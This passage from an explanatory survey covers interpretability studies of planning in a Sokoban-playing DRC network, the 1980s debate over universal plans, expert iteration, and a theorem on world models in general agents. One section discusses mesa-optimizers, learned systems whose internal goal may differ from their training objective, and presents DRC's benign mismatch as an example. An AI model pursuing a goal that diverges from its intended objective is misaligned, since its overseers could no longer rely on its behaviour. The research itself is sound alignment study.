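where $w_k$ is a list of 32 weights. The answer with the highest score is the prediction. Five answers need only 160 weights, so the probe has little capacity to work anything out for itself.

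Accuracy would be misleading because the player never touches most squares. If "never" were right for 80% of squares, a probe that always gave this answer would be 80% accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which is the average of separate scores for each of the five answers. The probe in this example would have a macro F1 of only about 0.18 out of 1.

Probes that read the network's memory scored far higher than probes that read the board directly. Including the eight surrounding squares clearly helped the board probes but hardly improved the memory probes, so the network seems to store the plan for each square at that square's position in memory. Scoring higher than the board probes is weak evidence of planning, though, because a linear probe can compute very little from a raw board, and a network with good heuristics and no plan might also hold information about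 where boxes tend to go.

When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Early in the level, they often showed a complete solution. Most mistakes were in the player's walk between pushes, with far fewer in the box routes. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network mainly plans the box routes and adds the walking where it needs it.

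### A plan that changes while the board stays the same

To see how these routes form, Bush and colleagues forced the agent to stand still for five steps at the start of each of 1,000 levels. This gave the network 15 extra passes through its modules. The probes' predictions of what the player would later do became more accurate over these passes, although the board had not changed.

In some hand-made levels, researchers could follow the changes route by route. One early plan pushed a box down a passage to the nearest target. It would have failed because the box would have blocked the passage, and the player could not have reached the side it had to push from next. Over the following passes, the arrows through the passage disappeared and a longer route replaced them. In another level, the plan sent two boxes to the same target in the first three passes, although one of them could reach only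 that target. By the fifth pass, the other box had a route to a different target.

The network extended several routes at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Bush and colleagues compare this to a parallel form of bidirectional search, a standard method that searches from the start and the goal at once. The routes also adapted in levels unlike those in training, including some with extra boxes, some where walls appeared or vanished partway through, and some with no player.

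These examples are the main evidence for the second condition, evaluation, and are weaker than the evidence for the other two. Bush and colleagues built the levels so that the plans would be easy to see, and they chose which examples to show. They write that the agent "appears to realize" that a route will fail, but the arrows don't show whether the network predicted the blocked passage or had learned to avoid passages of that shape.

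### Forcing the agent to take the longer route

The third condition requires the plan to influence the agent's actions. A probe can succeed by reading information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues changed the activations and watched what the player did. The probe's weights for an answer also show which change in the activations would make the network represent that answer more strongly. To make a square look more like answer $k$, they added those weights to the memory at that square:

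$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers made 25 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 25 with a short and a long route for a box. Rotating and mirroring each level gave 200 of each type. Without interference, the agent took the short route. At every step, they added the "never" weights along the short route. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the player or the box had passed that point. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random weights of similar size.

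| What the intervention redirects | Weights added | First module | Second module | Third module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route | From the trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box route | From the trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box route | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random weights often worked too, and their success rates varied across sets, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The result for box routes in the first module is therefore not very convincing. In the third module, the gap between 80.6% and 4.1% is hard to explain unless the network uses the information that the probe reads. The decoded routes also changed with the behaviour, so the agent seems to have followed a different plan.

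Part of the effect may have another explanation. No box ever leaves a wall square, so the probe learned its "never" weights partly from walls. Adding them along the short route may have made the network treat the route as blocked, which would change its representation of the level and only indirectly its plan. The FAR.AI group ran a test that avoids this problem by changing the direction on a single square.

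Bush and colleagues also examined 50 versions of the network, saved every million steps early in training. For each, they measured how well the probes could read the two facts and how many more of 1,000 medium levels the network solved when given five thinking steps. The two measures rose together. Extra time helped reliably only after the network had formed the representations, as one would expect if it uses that time to improve the plan. However, many abilities improve together early in training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions.

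### Long plans on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) worked at the same time as the Cambridge group and adapted its probes. They trained their own DRC(3,3) and tested it on hard levels, which a player cannot solve by greedily pushing each box to the nearest target. Their box probe predicted box moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. A typical solution to an unfiltered level takes about 30 steps, so the activations can hold a whole solution in advance.

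Their intervention is more precise than adding a fixed list of weights. If $h$ is the list of activations at a square and $p$ the probe's weights for a direction, they made the smallest change to $h$ that raises the probe's score for that direction to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

They also set the scores for the other directions to zero, then checked whether the box moved in the new direction. Over 24,000 cases, it did so 49.3% of the time. Many failures occurred where the new push would have led to an obvious deadlock, so Taufeeque and colleagues also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked, which gave 82.5%. This figure is generous because it allows three attempts. The equivalent figures for the probe that predicts the player's own route were only 7.1% and 20.7%, which fits Bush and colleagues'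 suspicion that the box routes are primary.

When the researchers stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest this happened because they had changed only one square, so the rest of the memory still held information that contradicted the change. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the network checks its plans.

### Pacing before the first push

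Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) repeated the thinking-time test of Guez and colleagues on their own network. Six thinking steps raised its success on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points, to 81.3%, but success declined slightly with more than 16 steps. The gain was largest on levels with long solutions. On levels that the network solved only with extra thinking steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early when it ran without them. The extra steps seem to help by stopping the agent from making an irreversible push before its plan is complete.

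The agent sometimes takes this time on its own by walking in a circle and returning to the same square without touching a box, although each step reduces its reward by 0.1 in this version of the game. Taufeeque and colleagues collected 13,702 such cycles, most of which began in the first five steps of a level. They suspected that the agent had learned during training to pace until its plan was ready, and they tested this in several ways.

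First, they compared the plan during cycles with the plan at the same time steps in other levels. At the start of a cycle, the box probe had an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% elsewhere, so the agent cycled when its plan was poor. The plan then improved faster during cycles, by 0.96 points per step against 0.60 elsewhere. Second, they gave the agent six thinking steps at the start, and about three quarters of the early cycles disappeared. When they replaced a cycle with an equal number of thinking steps, the player followed the same path for at least 30 steps afterward in at least 60% of levels. Finally, they trained versions that could also stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These agents stood still more often and cycled less, while the total time they spent on both stayed about the same.

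The last experiment is strong evidence that the pacing is not an accident, because an agent that wandered out of confusion would have no reason to switch to waiting when waiting was penalized less. As with thinking steps, though, the extra time could also help an agent that relies on heuristics, so the result doesn't show what the agent computes during that time.

### How the network builds a route

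Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) addressed that question in *Interpreting learned search* by studying the weights of the network from the FAR.AI group's earlier work. The final version of their paper, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, is titled *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

The network has three modules with 32 channels each, and each channel is a grid of numbers. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found 59 that hold routes, which they call path channels. Twenty of these describe box moves and ten describe the player's moves, each in one direction. For example, a high activation at a square in a "box down" channel means that a box on that square will move down. The other 29 combine several directions. The path channels contain the information that the probes had decoded.

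Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions at different times. The long-term channel holds the later move until the player has made the earlier one, and the later move then passes to the short-term channel.

To test whether these channels store the plan, the researchers erased what each group of channels had accumulated over earlier steps. The success rate fell by 57.6% after they erased the 59 path channels and by 10.5% after they erased the 37 others. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so group size doesn't fully explain the difference.

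A route takes shape in these stages:

1. The first layers of the network detect boxes, targets and the player, and write short pieces of route next to them. The pieces run away from a box and toward a target.
2. Filters that Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels lengthen each piece by one square per update. One set works forward from boxes and the other works backward from targets. By default, the route continues in a straight line. Weaker filters start a turn, which wins out mainly when the straight line stops.
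3. Other channels mark walls, boxes and targets, and they add negative activation at these squares. This keeps a route from running through a wall or past its target.
4. If a route hits a dead end, the negative activation travels back along it, carried by the same filters that built it. The route fades, and a turn that was too weak before can take its place.
5. If two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other. The stronger one survives, a mechanism known as winner-takes-all.
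6. The channels for the player's moves copy the box routes, shifted to the square from which the player must push, and add the walk to get there. Further channels pick out the arrow at the player's current position, and the last layers turn it into a move.

The fifth stage turns a small difference between channels into a decision. As a made-up example, suppose that "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5. Each update multiplies a channel's activation by 1.5, subtracts 0.8 times the other channel's activation and keeps the result between 0 and 1. The activations are 0.50 and 0.27 after one update, 0.53 and about 0.01 after two, and 1 and 0 after four. In the real network, when Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the two channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

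The researchers tested the fourth stage in a level where the route growing backward from the target ran up to a wall, turned, and hit a second wall. Negative activation from the second wall spread back to the last junction, and the route took the other branch. When they made the activation at the second wall positive, the network kept the blocked route and extended it through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change stopped a route from fading in 85% of cases for long-term channels but 49% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative activation in the short-term channels, such as winner-takes-all.

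The account also explains why the network fails on large boards. Activation fades as a route gets longer, and the network was trained only on small boards, so its longer routes die out. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the filters that update and maintain the routes by 1.2. The network then solved winding levels of up to 25 × 25 squares, whereas the original had failed at 16 × 16. It still failed on larger boards, and stronger multipliers made the activations chaotic. Repairing a failure with a targeted change to the weights is good evidence that the researchers have identified the right mechanism.

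### Why shorter routes usually win

The agent is penalized for every step and usually takes the shortest route, but its path channels do not encode the length of a route. The network tends to choose the shorter route because it finishes constructing that route first.

In a simplified version of the process, a route grows by one square at each end per update, so a route of seven squares is complete after four updates and a route of 13 squares after seven. Once a box has a complete route, the route's activation strengthens and winner-takes-all competition removes the unfinished alternatives. The network can therefore select the shorter route without having to compare lengths.

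If this is right, the network should choose the longer route when that route has a head start. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with routes of these lengths and wrote both into the network's memory, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one, with 13 squares, which reached the target with the stronger activation. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one.

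A planner that compared the total reward of the two routes would have chosen the seven-square route both times. In ordinary levels, the network chooses the same route as such a planner without comparing rewards. It therefore behaves as if it were minimising steps, and observing it only on those levels would not have revealed that its choice of route does not depend on the number of steps.

### Whether the network searches

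Bush and colleagues interpret what these networks do as a parallel bidirectional search. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) concluded, with low confidence, that DRC does not search. They found no sign that it held several plans at once or compared their values, and a probe for the value of each plan failed. The levels on which the network needed more thinking time were also not the ones on which A*, a standard search algorithm, examined more positions. They thought the network might simply refine one plan using heuristics.

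Their 2025 analysis moved much closer to the view of Bush and colleagues. It found competing routes in the same activations, along with one mechanism that extends the routes and another that selects among them. It also suggests why the earlier tests failed. A* examines arrangements of the whole board one at a time, while DRC extends routes for several boxes at once, so there is little reason to expect their workloads to match. The strength of a route is also spread over the squares along it, so a probe for a single number per plan could easily miss it.

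The missing value comparison is not strong evidence against search in the ordinary sense. Breadth-first search, a standard textbook search algorithm, explores positions in order of their distance from the start and stops when it reaches the goal. It finds a shortest route without scoring routes against each other. DRC similarly prefers the route that connects first.

However, the similarity holds for one box at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) list four components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a transition model that determines which states an action can lead to, a heuristic for choosing what to explore, and a value function for choosing among finished plans. They find a counterpart to each in DRC, but the representation of states is incomplete. The network treats the boxes separately, and each module keeps its own version of the routes. It has no single representation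 of the board as it would look after several pushes.

Much of Sokoban's difficulty comes from boxes getting in each other's way. A tree search would simulate moving the first box, then plan the second box's route on the resulting board. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain what determines the order in which DRC pushes boxes, or why it sometimes switches from one box to another and back. The example with two boxes and one target shows that routes do affect each other, but competing for a target is among the simplest conflicts between boxes.

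The evidence therefore suggests that the network searches for workable routes by extending alternatives, dropping those that hit obstacles and committing to one that remains. Under the narrow definition, which requires a planner to compare the predicted consequences of possible moves, DRC plans the routes of single boxes. Nobody has shown that it compares complete solutions to a level.

The interpretation as bidirectional search may also be the hardest part to reach from the data. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave AI agents a trained network and asked whether it plans. The agents recovered on average 75.8% of the findings of Bush and colleagues, but not the bidirectional search. Chung also co-wrote the paper by Bush and colleagues.

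### Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues also present DRC as an example of a mesa-optimizer, a term Hubinger and others introduced in 2019 for a learned system that itself optimizes for a goal. The worry is that training could produce such a system with a goal that differs from the one it was trained on. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, nobody had an example when the term appeared, and it remained unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal. They say DRC has an internal planning process and a learned value function that differs from the reward in harmless ways. The reward includes a penalty for each step, while the path channels ignore the length of a route.

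In their conference slides for *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues treat search and optimization as the same thing, an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best by some criterion. On this definition, the claim is only as strong as the evidence that the network searches. DRC considers several routes and keeps one, so it meets a loose reading of the definition, but showing that it keeps the best one by some criterion is harder.

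The supposed value function is the strength of activation along a route. It depends on whether the route hits a wall, how early its two halves meet, and whether it runs straight, which are all properties of how the network builds routes. In the slides, Taufeeque and colleagues call it "sort of a value function". The longer-route experiment fits two descriptions equally well. DRC could have a goal slightly different from its reward, namely to complete any valid route as quickly as possible. Or it could have a procedure that produces good routes on the levels it trained on, and no goal separable from that procedure.

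A direct test would be to find the part of the network that specifies the goal, change it, and see whether the same machinery then plans for a different goal. The channels that mark targets are an obvious place to start, since the backward routes begin at the targets. Without such a test, calling DRC a "mesa-optimizer" is defensible in the sense that one could call a route-finding program an optimizer. This doesn't mean that the network has more general aims, and the researchers describe the mismatch with the reward as benign.

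### How far the findings reach

Sokoban is an unusually favourable case for learning to plan and for detecting plans. DRC's memory is laid out like the board, and its filters carry information one square at a time, which is also how far a push moves a box. A plan can therefore be a set of arrows on a map, and a single small filter can represent a transition that applies everywhere on the board. In a task without such a layout, a network might plan in a form that these probes would not find, or might not learn to plan at all. Bush and colleagues report preliminary probing results from a simplified Pac-Man, which is also a grid game, and say it remains an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

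The range of networks is also small. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in DRC networks with other numbers of modules and passes, and in a ResNet. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also found a causally represented plan in a ResNet, although that network has no memory between moves. The detailed account of the algorithm covers only DRC(3,3). Four more training runs from different random starting weights produced similar path channels and extension filters, so the account is unlikely to describe a quirk of one network. But the evidence comes from a small circle of researchers. Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI is an author of both groups' papers, and the 2025 study used the network from the 2024 one.

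Even for that network, the account is incomplete. Twenty-one of the 96 channels have no label. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes which plan the network chooses for reasons unrelated to which plan is better. Taufeeque and colleagues believe that the unlabelled channels act as heuristics and affect the moves only through the path channels. The unlabelled channels seem to affect play mostly on difficult levels, where foresight matters most. Even with extra computation time, the network solves only about half of the hard set.

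## A policy or value function as a finished plan

The routes DRC builds exist only while it plays a level, but its weights stay fixed after training. In the last of the five senses, these stored weights can themselves be a plan, like directions a driver wrote down the night before.

### Why a table of values can count as a plan

The best example is an agent that knows the optimal action values $q_*$ exactly and always takes the action with the highest one. Substituting the Bellman optimality equation into itself expresses each of these values through the values $k$ moves later:

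$$q_*(s,a) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\bigl[R_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1}R_{t+k} + \gamma^k v_*(S_{t+k}) \,\big|\, S_t = s, A_t = a\bigr]$$

where $\pi$ chooses the actions after the first. A search of any depth that puts $v_*$ at the end of every line therefore returns the numbers already in the table. In the corridor, the entry of 0.729 for going right in cell 1 equals $0 + 0.9\,(0 + 0.9\,(0 + 0.9 \times 1))$, which is the whole walk to the right end. An agent that reads this entry and an agent that searches to the end take the same action in every state, provided they break ties alike.

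Since the equation has only one solution, the table must also account for distant rewards. Small errors in the table do little harm. The two actions in the corridor are closest in value in cell 2, where going right is worth 0.81 and going left 0.656, so the agent still goes right everywhere if no estimate is off by more than 0.07.

### Universal plans

Planning researchers argued over this idea in the late 1980s. A classical planning program received one starting state and one goal and produced a sequence of actions, which could fail as soon as something unexpected happened. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed a planner that received only the goal. Because the robot's starting state and later events weren't specified, the planner had to produce a reaction for each situation it anticipated. Schoppers called this a universal plan and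 suggested that it "compactly represents every classical plan". The environment's behaviour determines which part of the plan the robot carries out.

In reinforcement learning terms, a universal plan is a policy that a program computes from a model. Schoppers, however, regarded its rules as advice to a robot's control program rather than as a bare table. In his dissertation, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (1989), he writes that the control program can usually find something to do before any planning, though its choice may be late or seriously wrong. The planner then adds rules that steer the program around pitfalls.

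Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, called the approach "an (almost) universally bad idea". He defined a universal plan as an arbitrary function from the possible situations to actions that the agent can execute immediately. Without the requirement of immediate execution, a table of situations and actions could contain the entry "think about it and decide", which is ordinary planning. He ignored the computation needed to build the table and asked only how large it would have to be.

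One of his examples is stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can be in more than $9! = 362{,}880$ situations, and the plan needs an action for each. Chess is worse because a universal plan must contain a reply to every move the opponent might make, whereas a player who sees a way to win the opponent's queen can stop thinking there and work out the rest later.

### The counting argument

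Suppose a robot has three sensors that each read 0 or 1, and every combination of readings can occur. The robot can then face $2^3 = 8$ situations. If it has a single yes-or-no decision, such as whether to move, a plan assigns yes or no to each situation, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible plans. A fourth sensor doubles the situations to 16 and squares the number of plans, to 65,536.

Ginsberg compared the number of plans with the number of electronic circuits that could hold them. His circuits consist of gates with two inputs and one output, and there are 16 types of gate. Each input of a gate, and each of the robot's $a$ actuators, takes its signal from one of the $g$ gates or the $n$ sensors. The number of different circuits with $g$ gates is therefore at most

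$$16^g\,(g+n)^{2g+a}$$

With four sensors, one actuator and one gate, this gives $16 \times 5^3 = 2{,}000$ circuits for 65,536 plans, so most plans need at least two gates. The table shows the fewest gates that could give enough circuits for all the plans, again with one actuator.

| Sensors | Situations | Possible plans | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | $2^{16}$ | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | $2^{1{,}024}$ | 63 |
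| 20 | 1,048,576 | $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ | about 31,000 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | $2^{1.07\text{ billion}}$ | about 20 million |

With ten sensors, circuits of up to 50 gates can express fewer than one in $10^{68}$ possible plans, so a plan drawn at random will almost certainly need more than 50. Ginsberg concluded that the size of a universal plan generally grows exponentially with the number of sensors. An agent should instead observe its situation and think before acting.

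The weak point is the phrase "drawn at random". The argument shows that most conceivable plans are too large to store, but the plans people want may not be typical. For example, if a robot should move whenever an odd number of its 20 sensors read 1, a table for this rule has 1,048,576 rows, yet 19 gates are enough to compute it. Ginsberg saw this and replied that anyone relying on it must show that real tasks have compact plans. He doubted that they do, because sensible decisions can depend on so many details. If a baby keeps knocking over one of your blocks, you might carry both blocks together or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice could even depend on whose baby it is.

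### Caches and penguins

According to Schoppers's *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), a universal plan trades memory for time by storing reactions for classes of situations, so the agent can respond sooner. He considered both extremes of this trade undesirable and argued for using more space than Ginsberg would allow.

In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994), Schoppers objected that Ginsberg's count had treated the sensor readings as independent. Many combinations of readings never occur, so plan size should depend on the number $w$ of states the world can actually be in. The size of an average plan then grows as $w/\log w$, which is still enormous. But in a world with $N$ blocks and roughly $N^N$ states, his universal plans grew only as $N^3$. For ten blocks, that means a plan size of about a thousand in a world with roughly ten billion states. Schoppers attributes the slower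 growth to variables, which let one rule apply to whichever block is currently in the way.

*Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman, 1989) attacked the argument more directly. Ginsberg's count applies to any computation with many inputs, so it would also prove that vision is impossible. Real tasks have structure that a small circuit can exploit. Chapman also pointed out that an agent can keep some memory, whereas a universal plan depends only on the current sensor readings.

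Chapman then built Blockhead, a program that solves a generalised version of the fruitcake problem by copying any stack of blocks it is shown. Its decision circuit has 152 gates. A simulated visual system gives it a few markers that it can move around the scene. Blockhead moves one marker to the bottom of the stack it has to copy and finds another block with the same letter. It moves anything on top of that block to the table, adds the block to the copy, and moves the first marker up one block. In Chapman's demonstration there were 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about $10^{56}$ ways, and he says Blockhead acts correctly in all of them.

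The count of 152 gates excludes the visual system, which does much of the processing. Ginsberg had criticised another researcher for solving the fruitcake problem with special sensors, such as one that detected how much of the word was complete. Chapman answers that, apart from its ability to read letters, Blockhead's visual operations are general ones that people also seem to have. This distinction seems fair, though he simplified the visual system by giving it direct access to the simulated blocks.

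Blockhead is an awkward example for the view that a policy is a finished plan, because Chapman denies that it or Pengi, his earlier program for playing a video game, has a plan at all. He thinks such programs do well because they avoid representing the irrelevant details that make planning require so much computation.

In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), Ginsberg agreed that some reactive plans specify an action for every situation, while others cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. He objected to relying on the first kind, but he had never thought it impractical to plan ahead for all the reasonably likely situations.

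### What function approximation changes

A version of this count also applies to neural networks, because their size is limited. If each of DRC's 2.0 million weights takes 32 bits, the weights have at most $2^{64\text{ million}}$ possible settings, fewer than the $2^{67\text{ million}}$ possible policies for a yes-or-no decision based on 26 binary features. Recording which inner squares of a Sokoban level are walls takes 64 binary features alone, so DRC can't store an arbitrary answer for every level. It can do well only because good answers in different levels have a lot in common, as Chapman expected of real tasks.

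A network can also be wrong in some situations. Ginsberg thought approximate plans were suitable for fast activities such as playing a video game but too inflexible for tasks that call for thought. He suggested that the ability to do better by spending more mental effort might separate cognitive from noncognitive behaviour. Guez and colleagues later used a similar idea in their thinking-time test. Ginsberg also noted that an agent with an approximate plan needs a label on the situations where the plan fails, so that it knows when to stop and think. An ordinary policy network has no such label and produces an action for any input.

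Jonsson and Backstrom proved in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* that some planning problems have no universal plan that is small, fast and complete, however the plan is represented, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. A plan is small and fast if its size and its computing time per action grow only polynomially with the problem, and complete if it reaches the goal from every state where this is possible. The polynomial hierarchy is a ladder of complexity classes that starts with P and NP, and most theorists believe that it doesn't collapse.

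Their proof turns logical formulas into planning problems. The starting state records which clauses a formula contains. The agent's actions set each variable to true or false and then tick off the clauses those values satisfy. The goal is to tick off every clause in the formula. For formulas with $n$ variables, no solution takes more than $8n^3 + 2n$ actions. A complete universal plan for this goal would have to work for every formula with $n$ variables, so following it for that many steps would show whether the formula can be true. If the plan were also small and fast, it would efficiently solve a problem that theorists believe has no efficient method.

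The theorem means that no training method can compress every complete plan into a network that is both small and fast. It concerns the hardest cases in a general class of problems, so it is consistent with Schoppers's small plans for blocks and with a network that solves 99% of Sokoban levels.

Jonsson and Backstrom also show that the difficulty disappears if we drop either requirement. Without the limit on size, a huge decision tree can store the right action for every state and return it quickly. Without the limit on time, a small program can compute a shortest plan from scratch before every move, carry out the first action and discard the rest. It has to be a shortest plan, because otherwise the program might flip an irrelevant switch on, start its next plan by flipping it off, and repeat this forever.

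A lookup table and a program that does decision-time planning are both universal plans in this sense, because both assign an action to every state.

### Training a network on the results of search

Distillation means training a network to reproduce the output of a more expensive computation. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, built a learning method on it, which they call expert iteration. A tree search plays the part of the expert and a neural network that of the apprentice. They tried it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides with a chain of stones. Each round has four steps:

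1. The network plays games against itself, which supplies positions to learn from.
2. The tree search works out what to play in a sample of these positions.
3. Training adjusts the network to reproduce the search's results.
4. The next round's search uses the improved network to decide which moves to examine.

The simplest training target is the move that the search chose. The visit shares that AlphaZero and MuZero learn from carry more information. If $n(s,a)$ is the number of visits to move $a$ and $n(s)$ the total, the loss is

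$$-\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Suppose the search visits three moves 500, 480 and 20 times. One network gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. If the training target is only the chosen move, here the first, both networks have a loss of 3.0. If the target is the visit shares, the losses are 1.6 and 2.9, so training penalizes a preference for the nearly equal second move much less than a preference for the poor third one.

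The distilled network examined no continuations, yet it won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned to imitate, so the two were about equally strong. When Anthony and his co-authors used the network to guide the search, the guided search won 97% of its games against the original search. Their final program also beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program.

*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classes expert iteration as a form of approximate policy iteration. Jack's car rental program improved its policy by looking one move ahead, while expert iteration uses a search that looks several moves ahead. According to the paper, the network is needed because, unlike a search, it can generalise across positions. AlphaZero's training loop works the same way.

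This is the best modern case for treating a policy as a stored plan. A program looked ahead and compared moves, and the network retains enough of the results to play just as well. Likewise, MuZero's policy network performed almost as well without search at test time in most tasks, but much worse in Go, so how much a network can store varies with the task.

### The case against

Planning is a process that can produce a policy. The arrows in the corridor could have come from value iteration, Q-learning, an engineer's guess or a lucky initial setting. If every policy is a plan, then "always go left" is one too, and we can't learn from the word how the agent came to act well.

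Schoppers's idea of a cache suggests a narrower definition, under which a policy counts as a finished plan only if it stores the results of earlier planning. But then one of two identical tables could be a plan and the other not, because value iteration produced the first and trial and error produced the second. Applying the definition would also require knowing the agent's history, which we can't learn by examining the agent.

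The other objection starts from the earlier point that action values don't reveal where a move leads. Suppose we change one move in the corridor. Going right from cell 1 no longer leads to cell 2 but jumps straight to the right end and pays 0.729. These are the optimal action values in both worlds:

| Cell | Going left | Going right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
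| 4 | 0.81 | 1 |

No entry in the table changes. Cell 1 is still worth 0.729, so going left from cell 2 is still worth $0.9 \times 0.729 = 0.656$. An agent with this table goes right from cell 1 in both worlds. In one, it makes four moves and collects a reward of 1 at the end, and in the other, the episode ends after one move.

Many other worlds fit this table. A move with value $q_*(s,a)$ can lead to any destination $s'$, as long as its reward is $q_*(s,a) - \gamma v_*(s')$. For example, going right from cell 1 could leave the agent where it is, with a reward of 0.0729 each time. Each of the eight moves has six possible destinations, counting both ends, so $6^8 = 1{,}679{,}616$ deterministic worlds fit the table.

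The usual notion of a plan includes some idea of what comes next, such as the sequence of future actions in Taufeeque and colleagues' definition. The arrows for the corridor give such a sequence only to someone who also knows which cell each move leads to.

A defender of stored plans can reply that the table becomes much more informative when combined with the rewards. If we know that going right from cell 1 gives no immediate reward, the next state must have value $0.729 / 0.9 = 0.81$, so it must be cell 2, the only cell with that value. This works because no two cells share a value and no move has a random result. A recent theorem shows that a policy that serves many different goals restricts the possible worlds further. An agent can also store more than values, for example how often it expects to visit each state. But an agent that only picks the largest entry uses none of this information.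 Researchers rely on this difference between having information and using it when they test for planning by changing the world after the agent has learned.

### What each side has to grant

If a policy counts as a finished plan, then a plan may contain no prediction of what will happen. The definition also needs a further condition, such as that the policy came from planning or gives near-optimal results. Otherwise, any arbitrary rule would count as a plan. Even if a policy meets that condition, the agent following it doesn't necessarily plan.

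Anyone who denies that a policy can be a plan has to accept that looking ahead improves an agent's actions only if its stored values are inaccurate or its world has changed. Opponents also can't rely on the size of the table, because the counting argument applies to arbitrary plans, while distilled networks exploit regularities.

"Finished plan" is probably the wrong description of DRC. Its weights don't contain a route for a level it has never seen, but they contain the filters that build one during play. Ginsberg asked whether an agent could have an explicit description of its universal plan, and the alternative he had in mind was a method for computing each action, such as "invoke the planner". DRC seems to have learned such a method in training, and it has to run that method again on every new level.

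## Whether a capable policy must contain a model of its environment

If planning needs a model, as Sutton and Barto's definition requires, then a network like DRC, which was trained without one, can plan only if it has acquired a model anyway. Researchers have long disagreed about whether capable agents must acquire one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that agents can behave intelligently by acting on what they sense, without representing the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) defended the opposite view in *General agents contain world models*, proving that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its policy is enough to calculate how its environment works.

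### What the theorem assumes and proves

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent always sees the true state. The environment must also be communicating, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other.

The agent receives goals instead of rewards. A simple goal is to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal of depth $d$ is a sequence of $d$ simple goals that the agent must achieve in order. Goals can also contain alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

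Richens and colleagues assume that the agent always picks the same action in the same circumstances and has a bounded failure rate $\delta$. This means that for every goal up to depth $d$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance any agent could have. If $\delta$ is 0.25 and the best possible chance is 80%, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. They assume nothing about how the agent was built or trained.

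Let $p$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The theorem states that the policy alone determines an estimate $\hat p$ with

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(d-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $p = 0.7$ and an optimal agent, the error is at most 0.145 at depth 21 and at most 0.0145 at depth 2,001. Greater depth can also make up for a high failure rate. At depth 20,001, the error is at most 0.0145 even for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, because an agent cannot learn to achieve every kind of long-horizon goal without also learning the transition probabilities.

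### Reading a probability from the agent's choices

The proof is constructive, so it comes with a procedure for extracting the model. Suppose that cell 2 of the corridor is slippery. A move right from there reaches cell 3 with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the agent in cell 2. Suppose also that reaching an end no longer finishes the episode, so the agent can always walk back. Someone who can give the agent goals, but knows nothing about the floor, can estimate the 0.7 as follows:

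1. Pick the transition to measure, here moving right from cell 2 and arriving in cell 3. Each arrival counts as a success. Also pick a second action, here moving left.
2. Fix a number of tries $n$, say 10.
3. Offer the agent a goal with two alternatives. It can step right first and then try the transition 10 times with at most $r$ successes, or it can step left first and then try it 10 times with more than $r$ successes.
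4. Record the agent's first step, which shows which alternative it is pursuing.
5. Raise $r$ until the agent first chooses "at most $r$". If this happens at $r^*$, the estimate is $(r^* - \tfrac12)/n$.

The agent can always get back to cell 2 and has no time limit, so its chance of success depends only on the outcomes of the ten tries. These follow the binomial distribution:

| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ successes | Chance of more than $r$ successes | First step of an optimal agent |
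|---|---|---|---|
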